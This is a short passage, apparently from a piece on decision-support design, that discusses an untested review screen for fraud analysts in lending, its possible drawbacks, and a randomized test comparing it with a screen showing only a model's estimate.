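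Nobody has tested these elements together. The first step could be hard to justify when a fraud analyst has only a minute per order, and the third could mislead if the two past applications are unusual. A lender could test the combination by randomly assigning applications to this screen or to one with only the model's estimate, then comparing losses and review times.
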